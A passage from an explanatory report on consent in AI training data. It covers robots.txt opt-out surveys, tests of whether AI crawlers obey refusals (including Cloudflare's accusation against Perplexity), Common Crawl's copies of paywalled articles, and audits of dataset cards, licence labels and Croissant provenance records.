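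There is no sign of another surge among popular sites since 2025. The 16.8% for the top 10,000 in November 2026 lies between the figures that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reported a year earlier for the top thousand (25.2%) and the top 100,000 (13.4%). The rankings differ, so this comparison could hide moderate growth, but probably not a doubling. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026 by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, gives a much higher figure of nearly four in ten top sites. This gap between surveys is not evidence of a trend, because differences in definitions alone can change the result substantially.

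### Refusals that arrive by default

A software supplier can change a country's refusal rate in weeks. Shoptet, an online-shop platform popular in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, now adds a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search and refuses AI training. Lawenda checked archived files from 25 shops and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's line, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Anyone comparing a July survey with an October one would have seen what looked like a sudden rise in Czech opposition to AI.

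Shop owners can change the setting. In October 2026, about 60% of the Czech Shoptet shops carried the refusal, about 1% had a line allowing every use, and the rest had neither. Across the suppliers whose sites Lawenda could identify, settings that refuse AI by default are active on 60–95% of a supplier's sites, while those that owners must switch on are active on at most 2.1%.

Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors and carries over 16% of internet traffic, has more influence than any shop platform. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes its July 2025 policy as blocking AI crawlers by default, while Lawenda describes it as asking the owners of new domains whether they want to block them. A block reflects the owner's choice only if the owner was asked.

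A block in Cloudflare's network doesn't appear in robots.txt, so most surveys miss it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues looked for such blocks by requesting pages under the names of AI crawlers. Among reputable news sites, 16.9% blocked both of the Anthropic crawler names they tried, and slightly more than half of those sites had no matching rule in robots.txt. Among misinformation sites, 9.8% blocked both names, and almost none of those had a matching rule. Some of these blocks are presumably general protection against bots rather than a decision about AI training, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

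### Sites that let AI crawlers in

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some sites, including the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers but refuse those of other AI companies. They attribute this to licensing deals. According to Cloudflare data cited in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI systems for access, OpenAI's GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often disallow and the one they most often explicitly allow.

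Many site owners want AI products to find and cite their pages but don't want developers to train on them. In November 2026, AnswerIndex found that only 6.7% of top sites blocked OpenAI's search crawler, well under half the share that blocked its training crawler. Some owners allow crawlers reluctantly, because more than a third of the crawler traffic that Cloudflare classifies comes from bots that serve several purposes, and a site that blocks one of those can lose its place in search results.

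About 11% of the top 10,000 sites also publish llms.txt, a file that points language models to a site's useful pages. The file is not reliable evidence of whether a site allows training. Southern (2026), in *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*, reports that Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files and found that most came from templates, so often nobody at the site had written them. Some contained crawler rules, which the format cannot enforce.

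### Is the data commons shrinking?

Longpre and colleagues described their findings as a rapid decline of the "data commons", the web text that anyone can collect and use. Permission to use this text has declined rapidly, but its availability has declined much less, because anyone can still download the pages already in C4, including those from websites that have since refused.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from the top million sites and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. This is far above the 8% that Fan and colleagues found, partly because popular sites refuse more often. Tokens from pages that have since been barred stay available unless a developer drops them, as the makers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) did by applying later refusals to older crawls.

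Refusals can reduce the supply of new text, and they do so unevenly. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites with a robots.txt refuse at least one AI crawler, against 60% of reputable news sites, so a developer who obeys every rule will lose a much larger share of reputable news than of misinformation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this effect in FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from outlets with high ratings for factual reporting fell by about 41%, and the share from highly partisan sites rose by about 12%. They do not claim that refusals caused either change. They also found no general decline in quality, as the share of text that an automated grader scored as educational rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

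Most of the loss falls on university groups and new companies, not on the large developers that provoked it. Large developers already hold years of old copies and can pay for licences. Smaller groups usually depend on Common Crawl. By April 2024, sites behind 13.3% of C4's head tokens had shut out its crawler. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them on subjects unrelated to AI. A little-known company with its own crawler may be an exception, facing fewer refusals than OpenAI because site owners haven't thought to name it.

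Refusals also affect web archives. In April 2024, sites behind 3.2% of C4's head tokens refused the Internet Archive, some of them to stop AI developers from getting their pages through it. The practical effect is uncertain because, as Longpre and colleagues note, the Archive may ignore rules addressed to the crawler name they counted. But when a site does drop out of the Wayback Machine, auditors lose the record they need of what its robots.txt used to contain. Fan and colleagues had to leave the Guardian out of their history of refusals because they could not get its old robots.txt files through the Archive's interface.

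Publishers reply that they should have had this control from the start. In 2023 the blogging platform Medium announced that it would block AI crawlers, saying that "AI companies have leached value from writers in order to spam internet readers". Traffic figures support this complaint. According to Cloudflare data cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, in mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic.

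The publishers have the stronger argument, since they had let crawlers copy their pages in return for readers, and AI developers did not send them readers. But the harm to researchers and archives is largely a side effect of a format that lets sites refuse particular crawlers but not particular uses. A site that adopts the shared training opt-out could refuse training and let CCBot back in. Many sites may hesitate, because they would then have to trust everyone who downloads Common Crawl's copies to honour the refusal.

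### What a model loses when its developer complies

Fan and colleagues tested whether honouring refusals makes models worse. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. One used the original FineWeb-Edu dataset, and the other used a version without pages from sites that, as of January 2025, refused all crawlers or any of eleven AI-related ones.

On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. To simulate every news publisher opting out, the researchers then removed 1,158 news sites from the filtered data, which barely changed the average (42.6%). But the compliant model did noticeably worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool a model.

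Medicine was the other exception. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a compliant model on 100 billion tokens beyond its original 1.6 trillion, with or without refused pages from particular fields. Adding pages from medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central raised its score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding refused news or science pages made no consistent difference. The medical pages may have helped more partly because there were more of them, about 10 billion tokens compared with about 1 billion for news.

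These results are encouraging for anyone who wants developers to comply, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Models this small do little better than guessing on some of the tests. On one test with two possible answers, the compliant model scored 57.5% and the other scored 52.2%. Without that test, the compliant model's average would be 0.3 points lower than the other's instead of higher. Larger models memorise more of what they read, so complying could reduce their scores more. Both models also trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison shows the effect of a different mix of text, but not the effect of having less text, which a developer who already uses most of the web would face.

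The filter also left in many copies of the works it was meant to exclude. Fan and colleagues found passages of 50 tokens or more that matched New York Times pages in 0.354% of the original documents and 0.267% of the filtered ones, often because another site had republished the article. About three-quarters of the overlap survived even though the filter removed the newspaper's own site. The researchers think this republishing is one reason why losing the news sites reduced performance so little. If so, the near-zero drop in performance reflects only the effect of obeying robots.txt, and a developer who also removed the republished copies could expect a larger loss.

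## Tests of whether crawlers obey

A refusal in robots.txt keeps text out of a developer's collection only if the developer's crawler obeys it. Anyone who runs a website can test whether crawlers obey by setting a rule, waiting for visits and reading the server log. The log records the time and network address of each request, along with the user agent the visitor gave.

A controlled experiment in 2025 used 40 days of logs from 36 websites and covered 130 bots that identify themselves by name. The experimenters changed robots.txt files in steps, from lenient rules to strict ones. The stricter the rule, the less often bots obeyed it. This matters for the newspaper in the earlier example, because a complete refusal is the strictest rule it can set. Search-optimisation bots, which collect data on how sites rank, obeyed most often. Search engine crawlers were among the least obedient, and AI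 assistants and AI data scrapers came in between.

A visit to a forbidden page isn't always disobedience. The crawler may be using a copy of robots.txt fetched before the rule changed. A tester can check this in the log, which also records when the crawler requested robots.txt. The visitor may also be an impostor, since any program can call itself GPTBot. An impostor's requests usually come from a different network than the real crawler's. In the 2025 experiment, impostors probably accounted for some of the violations attributed to bots that otherwise obeyed.

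### AI crawlers on two test sites

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested AI crawlers in particular. The researchers, from the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago, built two small websites. One disallowed every crawler with a single asterisk rule, and the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and waited six months, from September 2024 to March 2025.

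Nine AI crawlers visited the site without being prompted by the researchers. Five of them collect training data. Four of these, GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler, obeyed robots.txt, but ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file and crawled the site anyway. Three crawlers for search products, from OpenAI, Amazon and Apple, also obeyed. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, normally fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it. It visited once from a genuine OpenAI address without reading robots.txt. The researchers had not triggered this visit and could not explain it.

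So the best-known training crawlers did what their operators promise. The search crawlers also complied, which is harder to reconcile with the larger experiment, but three crawlers on two nearly empty sites are a small sample.

Most of the 24 AI user agents on the researchers' list never appeared in the server logs. Three of them, including Google-Extended, could not have appeared because no crawler uses those names. Googlebot fetches a page whether or not the site disallows Google-Extended, and Google decides afterwards whether to train on it, so server logs cannot show whether Google honors that request.

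The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the forbidden pages. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant each read robots.txt and stopped. Of the 23 outside crawlers behind apps that other companies had built for ChatGPT's store, only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it.

### Blocking, and who can use it

A site can also refuse to serve pages to a crawler, which does not depend on the operator's cooperation. Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" setting. They sent requests to their own site under more than 600 crawler names, with the setting off and then on, and found that it blocked 17 AI user agents. Cloudflare had not published a list of the crawlers it blocked, so its customers could not know which ones still got through.

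The setting also could not stop Google or Apple from training on a site's pages, because their search crawlers also collect training data. Robots.txt was the only practical way to refuse. According to PPC Land (2026), since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare customers who choose to block training also block crawlers that combine it with search, including Googlebot, unless they opt out.

These tools are of little use to authors who don't control a website. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why a polite notice on a website would stop these companies if copyright doesn't.

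The researchers then looked at 1,182 websites belonging to members of two US artists' associations. Over three-quarters used one of eight hosting services, most of which don't let artists edit robots.txt. Squarespace, the most popular, has a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. They attribute this to lack of awareness and poor explanations from the hosting companies.

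The sample may exaggerate how strongly artists in general feel. The researchers recruited through artists' social and professional networks, and more than half of the respondents used Glaze, a tool for protecting artwork from AI that one of the researchers, Shawn Shan, helped develop. But even artists who badly want to refuse often can't, which is another reason not to treat a missing rule as consent.

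### The Perplexity test

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Perplexity's product answers questions from live web pages. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had a commercial interest in the result of its test, but it described the test in enough detail for others to assess.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on several newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. Cloudflare put up a robots.txt file refusing all bots and added firewall rules against Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity answered with details of their content.

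Cloudflare's logs showed that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, another crawler requested the pages with the user agent of Chrome on a Mac. It rotated through IP addresses that were not on Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that this disguised crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, and the declared one 20 to 25 million. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and served a block page instead.

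Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for somebody else's traffic. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also said its traffic came from users' questions and was not stealth scraping.

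Perplexity may be right about the volume. Cloudflare said only that it recognised the crawler by combining machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't check its estimate. The test on the new domains is much harder to dismiss, because text from sites that nobody outside Cloudflare had reason to know about appeared in Perplexity's answers. Perplexity obtained pages that the sites had refused to give it, whoever operated the browser.

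Perplexity also argues that fetching a page on a user's behalf differs from crawling. This argument is serious, since Liu and colleagues note that the robots.txt standard does not clearly cover such fetches. In any case, Cloudflare tested how Perplexity answers questions and did not examine what anyone trains on.

### Why one compliance rate misleads

A training crawler collects pages in bulk for a future model. A fetcher loads a particular page to help answer a question somebody has just asked. Companies make different promises about the two, so a figure that combines them can't show whether training crawlers obey.

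OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates the request. PPC Land dates this position to 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed an earlier commitment to comply. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says that all three of its bots, including its fetcher, respect the file. ChatGPT-User did well in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Cloudflare, but those tests came before OpenAI's change, so the results may be out of date.

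The most widely quoted compliance figures come from TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages and so benefits when publishers stop relying on robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Digiday reports that the share had reached 30% by the last quarter of the year. For ChatGPT-User alone it was 42%. That figure comes mostly from weeks before OpenAI changed its documentation, so the new wording may describe what the fetcher was already doing.

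Part of the rise in the rate at which AI bots ignored robots.txt could have come from a change in the mix of traffic. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, TollBit recorded about 15% fewer training crawls and about 33% more fetches in the last quarter of 2025 than in the second. If fetchers ignore robots.txt more often than training crawlers do, this shift would raise the combined rate even if no bot changed its behavior.

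The mix of training crawlers and fetchers also differs from site to site. Suppose, for illustration, that training crawlers break the rules on 2% of their requests and fetchers on 40%. The combined rate would be about 34% on national news sites, where TollBit counted almost five fetches for every training request. The security company HUMAN Security puts training crawlers at 67.5% of all AI-driven traffic, according to Fortune (2026). If fetchers made up the rest, the combined rate would be about 14%. A reader could not tell from either combined rate that training crawlers obeyed on 98% of their requests.

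Another weakness of TollBit's rate is that it is a share of all AI requests, including requests to sites that refuse nothing, so it can rise simply because more publishers add rules. A bot that ignored robots.txt would have a rate of zero if no site refused it. The rate may therefore make newer fetchers look more compliant than they are. For example, only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data refuse Anthropic's Claude-User, so it has few rules to break there.

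According to PPC Land, TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), an edition titled "The Bad Bots", found that in the first half of the year about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had disallowed. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 30%, which was a share of requests and included training crawlers. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's bot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. The report counts Bytespider as a page fetcher, but Liu and colleagues classify it as a training crawler.

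TollBit also found that bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site. Its sample included 3,906 publishers, only 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. One researcher suggested that TollBit's mix of customers might explain its results. Data from Cloudflare and the bot-blocking company DataDome did not show the same regional gap in scraping, but those data measure traffic rather than whether bots obey the rules.

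The share of a crawler's requests that are for robots.txt doesn't measure compliance, because it mostly depends on how many pages the crawler fetches each time it checks the file. A crawler that reads robots.txt every morning and then fetches 700 permitted pages spends only 0.14% of its requests on the file, yet breaks no rule. Bytespider, on the other hand, requested the file and ignored it.

### What a server log misses

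All these rates cover bots that a site can identify. Many AI developers also obtain pages through outside scraping companies, and TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) describes how those companies avoid identification. TollBit bought top-tier subscriptions from several of them and pointed their scrapers at its own server. None of the scrapers requested robots.txt before taking the page, and all used the user agent of a current Chrome browser. One used at least ten IP addresses within a second. Others added false information to make it look as if they had arrived from a Google search.

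A publisher reading that log would see what looked like several readers and could not tell that a scraper had visited, let alone which AI developer, if any, had paid for the copy. TollBit's test shows that a log with no violations by GPTBot or ClaudeBot can't rule out other copying. It doesn't show how much scraped text ends up in training data, since developers can also buy scrapes to answer users' questions.

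Some scrapers collect a publisher's content without contacting its server. In its October 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity and three scraping companies, Reddit alleged that one of them, SerpApi, took Reddit content from Google's results pages. Reddit's server logs would not record this.

A log also doesn't record what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it, so one logged fetch can lead to any number of uses. TollBit demonstrated this with a web page that displayed a new code every second, so that the code in a chatbot's answer showed when the chatbot had last loaded the page. ChatGPT reused one copy for about 30 minutes, even for different users. Claude was still giving the original code when the test ended after 16 days.

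The purpose of a visit may also be unclear. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site allows both its search crawler and GPTBot. It also says it doesn't train directly on the pages ChatGPT fetches for users, but Liu and colleagues point out that the contents of those pages could still reach a model if the company trains on the resulting conversations.

### Copies from Common Crawl

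When a publisher refuses a developer's crawler, the developer can also download the text from Common Crawl without contacting the publisher. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archive contained large numbers of paywalled news articles and that AI developers had used them for training. Many news sites send the whole article to the browser and use a script to hide it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't run the script, so it saves the full text.

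TollBit's tests of commercial scrapers support this explanation. The scrapers consistently got past paywalls that ran in the browser. In the three cases where they failed completely, the publisher's server had withheld the text.

*The Atlantic* also accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers who had asked it to remove their work. Common Crawl had told some of them that removal was under way, but the magazine found no sign that anyone had modified the archive's content files since 2016. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told the magazine that the file format was meant to be immutable.

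Common Crawl rejected the accusations. It said that CCBot collects only publicly accessible pages, does not log in to websites and does not try to evade restrictions.

The two accounts of paywalls can both be true. The server sent the full article to anyone who requested it, as Common Crawl says, and the publisher plainly did not intend everyone to read it. The removal requests are a more serious issue for an auditor, because if the old files can't be changed, a publisher who asks for removal may stop new captures while every earlier capture stays available for download.

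Many publishers already know about this route. By June 2025, 81% of a group of TollBit's customers refused CCBot, while 73% refused GPTBot. But if CCBot had already fetched the newspaper's waiting-list article in March 2024, the newspaper's log would show only that one compliant visit, however many developers have since downloaded the article from the archive.

### What an obedient crawler proves

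Suppose the newspaper refuses GPTBot, watches its log for six months and finds that GPTBot never fetches a forbidden page. The newspaper now has good evidence that OpenAI's declared training crawler stayed away during that time, but it still doesn't know whether the waiting-list article is in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI could have collected the article before the refusal, found it in Common Crawl, bought it from a scraping company or picked up the partner site's reprint.

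A crawler that disobeys is stronger evidence, but it shows only that pages were collected. Bytespider took pages from a site that had refused it, and ByteDance may have trained on them, filtered them out or used them for another product. Cloudflare could connect a refused page to Perplexity's answers because the text was new and the answers came immediately. That connection is harder to make for a trained model, which may appear many months after the crawl, when its developer will have discarded most of the pages.

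Testing crawlers is still worthwhile because it is inexpensive, anyone with a website can do it, and a company will find it hard to explain breaking its own published promise. The results can also narrow a later investigation. If an article that the newspaper published after its refusal turns up in a model, and the developer's own crawler has obeyed throughout, the text probably came from somebody else's copy, and the developer should be able to say whose.

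## Audits of dataset cards and licence labels

Developers often train on datasets that somebody else assembled, and those datasets rarely include the robots.txt files of the original websites. They usually come with a dataset card, a document that describes the dataset's sources, contents, licence and limits. On Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing models and datasets, the card is the dataset's front page. If every card were complete and accurate, an auditor could trace a dataset to consent mostly by reading its card.

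The idea goes back to 2018, when Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, in which a dataset's makers would explain why they chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts contained, and who the speakers and annotators were. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, published in 2021, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Hugging Face's dataset card template covers similar ground in five sections and 17 subsections. The subsections on source data, personal information and licensing are the most useful to an auditor, but none of the 17 covers whether the people behind the source material agreed to its use.

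### How full the cards are

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with any text, although those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of cards had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% among datasets with no downloads. Even in the popular cards, only 2.1% of the text was in "Considerations for Using the Data", the section that covers social impact, bias and other limitations.

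A program did this counting by looking for the expected headings and checking for text beneath them, so a card whose source section contained only "collected from the internet" would have passed. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a closer reading of 321 cards, only 18% of which documented the source of the data.

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, which first appeared in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) looked for specific information about 100 popular datasets on four sites. Only two of the 38 datasets about people said anything about whether those people had consented. Only 19% of all the datasets stated when the data was collected, which an auditor needs to know to look up the consent signals of the time. The dataset with the fullest documentation contained over 300,000 news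 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but full documentation doesn't show that either publisher had agreed to the collection.

What uploaders document depends heavily on what they are asked to provide. Rondina and colleagues found licence information for every dataset they checked on two sites that have a field for it, but for only 48% of those on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face hosted 1,051,735 datasets in June 2026 according to *QQ* (2026), more than forty times as many as Yang and colleagues counted, so their percentages may no longer hold. The more recent *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets, of which only 10.2% had a language tag and 12.9% a tag for the intended task. If so few uploaders record the language of their data, probably few record where it came from.

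Popular datasets are still much better documented, at least in the research papers that introduce them. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked 602 such papers for 30 items of information and found that they included 64% of the items on average. Nearly every paper named the dataset's creators, and over 90% discussed limitations. But fewer than a quarter gave the collection period, a gap Rondina and colleagues also found. A language model produced the results for 500 of the papers without human review, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

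All these studies measure completeness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses the summaries that EU law requires. It distinguishes completeness (the necessary information is there) from correctness (the information is accurate). Auditors also need verifiability, meaning enough evidence for an outsider to check a statement without trusting its author. A card can meet one of these standards and fail another. Rondina and colleagues sensibly treat completeness as the first thing to examine, but most researchers have examined only that.

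### What the licence audits found

Accuracy is harder to measure because someone has to find out the right answer. The Data Provenance Initiative, the volunteer group behind *Consent in Crisis*, did this for licences by tracing 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used in post-training (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*).

For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (an index of research), and in the original paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required anyone adapting the data to release the result on the same terms (share-alike). If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest condition.

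The three sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators' searches reduced that to 31%. They judged the sites' information too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those percentages mix wrong labels with missing ones, and the detailed counts for Hugging Face separate them:

| What Hugging Face showed | Datasets |
|---|---|
| No licence, though the creators allowed commercial use | 677 |
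| No licence, though the creators restricted use | 217 |
| No licence, and the annotators found none either | 395 |
| A licence in the right category | 260 |
| A licence that was too permissive | 288 |
| A licence that was too strict | 21 |

About half of the licence labels on Hugging Face were more permissive than the dataset's actual licence, and almost none were stricter, so a permissive label was weak evidence of permission. A missing label was also weak evidence of refusal, because more than half of the unlabelled datasets had a licence that allowed commercial use.

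Mahari and colleagues think that the permissive errors arose mostly because uploaders took the licence for the code in a GitHub repository and applied it to the data. Some of the errors are debatable, however. The researchers treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms made up 12.3% of the recorded licences and may not bind people who only download a dataset that someone else generated.

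The group later extended the audit to speech and video. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of their sources. They found that 79% of text (measured in tokens), 55% of speech and 65% of video (both measured in hours) had a permissive licence, or none, despite coming from restricted sources. These figures are much higher than the 2023 error rates, partly because the comparison goes back a step further. A dataset's creators may have chosen its licence, and Hugging Face may have displayed it correctly, even though the source websites prohibited the use.

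Licence omissions have not become rarer. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 74.7% of all Hugging Face datasets had no recognisable licence tag. That count includes obscure datasets as well as popular ones, so it doesn't show that omissions have become more common.

### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose a university obtains the newspaper's archive for non-commercial research. It writes questions and answers about 5,000 of the articles, including the one on waiting lists, and publishes everything as dataset A under a non-commercial licence. A start-up then merges A with thirty other collections to make dataset B. The engineer who uploads B selects Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use, because the start-up's merging code has that licence. B's card describes the contents as question-answering data from public sources.

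A developer who finds B can read the Apache licence and confirm that the card names it, but she can't check the merge that dropped the non-commercial condition, because the card doesn't mention A. If it did, she could open A's card and see the conflict. Even then, she would have to rely on the university's account of what the newspaper had agreed to, since that contract is private.

In July 2026 the most widely used version of MiniLM, a small model for comparing sentences, carried an Apache-2.0 label, and 1,656 applications on GitHub used it. Jewitt and colleagues looked up its 21 declared training datasets and found that nine had no licence and three had share-alike terms. Books3, a more flagrant case, contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under the permissive MIT licence, although the rightholders had granted no rights. A Danish rightholders' group forced its withdrawal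 in 2023.

To find out how common such losses are, the same researchers, at Queen's University in Canada, traced 232,270 chains from datasets to the models trained on them and then to the applications that use those models. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the dataset, model and application had no declared licence. Share-alike terms carried over from dataset to application in 4.7% of the chains where they applied, and no type of licence with significant conditions carried over in more than 7%. Permissive licences carried over in 95.1%. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, found a similar pattern, with 3.9% of share-alike datasets leading to a model in the same licence category.

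Permissive dataset terms would usually survive into an application even if nobody checked them, because most software on GitHub has a permissive licence. The low survival rate for share-alike terms is more informative, but it isn't a rate of infringement, because share-alike conditions apply to adaptations of a work, and whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data is unsettled. A few popular datasets also dominate the totals. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases where a model with a definite licence was trained on an unlicensed dataset.

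The study is limited because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in machine-readable form, and this may be its most important figure for an auditor. For the other models, nobody can compare the model's licence with those of its data, however accurate the labels are.

The Queen's group also checked whether permissively labelled datasets included the documents their licences require. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of datasets labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause lacked the full licence text, and that only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. They argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. The missing documents are a legal risk but weak evidence of what the creators wanted, since someone who picks "MIT" from a menu presumably means to allow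 reuse. The missing copyright notice matters more for tracing, because without it an auditor may not know whom to ask.

### What a dataset's licence covers

Even an accurate licence label may not cover the newspaper's article, because people can license only the rights they hold, and a dataset's creators often hold rights in just part of it. Mahari and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its creators took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The creators could license the questions, and perhaps the selection and arrangement of the dataset, but the paragraphs still belonged to the people who wrote them.

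This causes few problems with Wikipedia, because its licence allows reuse on certain conditions. It matters a great deal for dataset A, because the university owns its questions and can let anyone use them, but it can pass on rights in the articles only if the newspaper held those rights and allowed it to.

The licence could matter more for the questions than for the articles. Mahari and colleagues expect US courts to be less willing to find fair use when a developer trains on material created specifically for training. Newspaper articles are written for another purpose, so the fair-use argument for training on them is stronger. A developer could therefore need the university's permission to train on the questions but still claim fair use for the articles.

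Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* that judging a dataset's legal risk requires tracing how it was redistributed, not just reading its licence. LG AI Research, where they work, has built a system to do this. Sohn (2025) reports in a company post that the system takes an average of 53 seconds per dataset, compared with more than 2,400 seconds for a human reviewer. At that speed, it could have traced all 1,858 datasets in the 2023 audit in little more than a day. But it can only follow documented links, and B's card has no link to A.

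### Machine-readable provenance

Two efforts aim to record those links in a standard form. The better established is Croissant, a dataset description format maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. A Croissant record is a structured file that lists a dataset's name, creators, licence and contents in machine-readable fields. Version 1.1, released in early 2026, can also record the dataset's sources, how it was processed, and which person or program was responsible for each step. According to MLCommons (2026), creators can also attach standard codes for permitted uses, such as "Non-Commercial Use", so that a program can check a proposed use against them.

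Companies outside AI research have backed a broader scheme, the Data Provenance Standards, written by a business consortium called the Data & Trust Alliance. OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance* (2025) announced a committee to turn them into formal technical standards, with members including IBM and Microsoft. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight areas the standards cover, including where the data came from, what has happened to it since, the legal authority to use it, and what users may not do with it.

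If the start-up had listed A as a source of B in a Croissant record, a program could have compared the two licences and flagged the conflict before anyone trained on B. Croissant can also store a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents, so a developer can confirm that her files are the ones the record describes. The record can name whoever performed each step, so even a false entry would have a name attached.

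Nothing in the format, including the checksum, can show where the text in a file came from, though. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a licence but not a list of source datasets, so a record for B with an Apache licence and no mention of A would be valid. The engineer could create such a record honestly if she mistakenly believed that the Apache licence covered the data. Making the licence compulsory could even produce more wrong labels, because an uploader who doesn't know the licence has to enter something.

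Adoption figures also overstate how much provenance is on record. By February 2026 about 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata, but hosting sites generate much of it automatically. Software can work out a dataset's structure from its files, but not the history of its contents. *Croissant Baker* (2026), for instance, describes a tool that generates records automatically, but the user has to supply any of Croissant's "responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as how the data was collected.

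NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now requires those fields for every dataset submitted in 2026, so completeness should improve quickly, but accuracy may not. Authors can have a language model draft the fields from their paper, and Arda and colleagues have released a tool for this. They tested such tools by comparing the drafts with the papers, which is the right way to test extraction. But if a paper is wrong about where its data came from, a draft that repeats the error would still get a perfect score. An extraction tool could also fill in B's record from B's card, but the record would then omit A because the card never mentioned it.

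A record would be much stronger if it contained something its author couldn't write alone. For example, the university could attach the newspaper's signed statement of what it had agreed to, and the start-up would have to pass that statement on with B. None of Croissant's required fields contains anything of this kind.

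## Audits of the training-data summaries that developers publish

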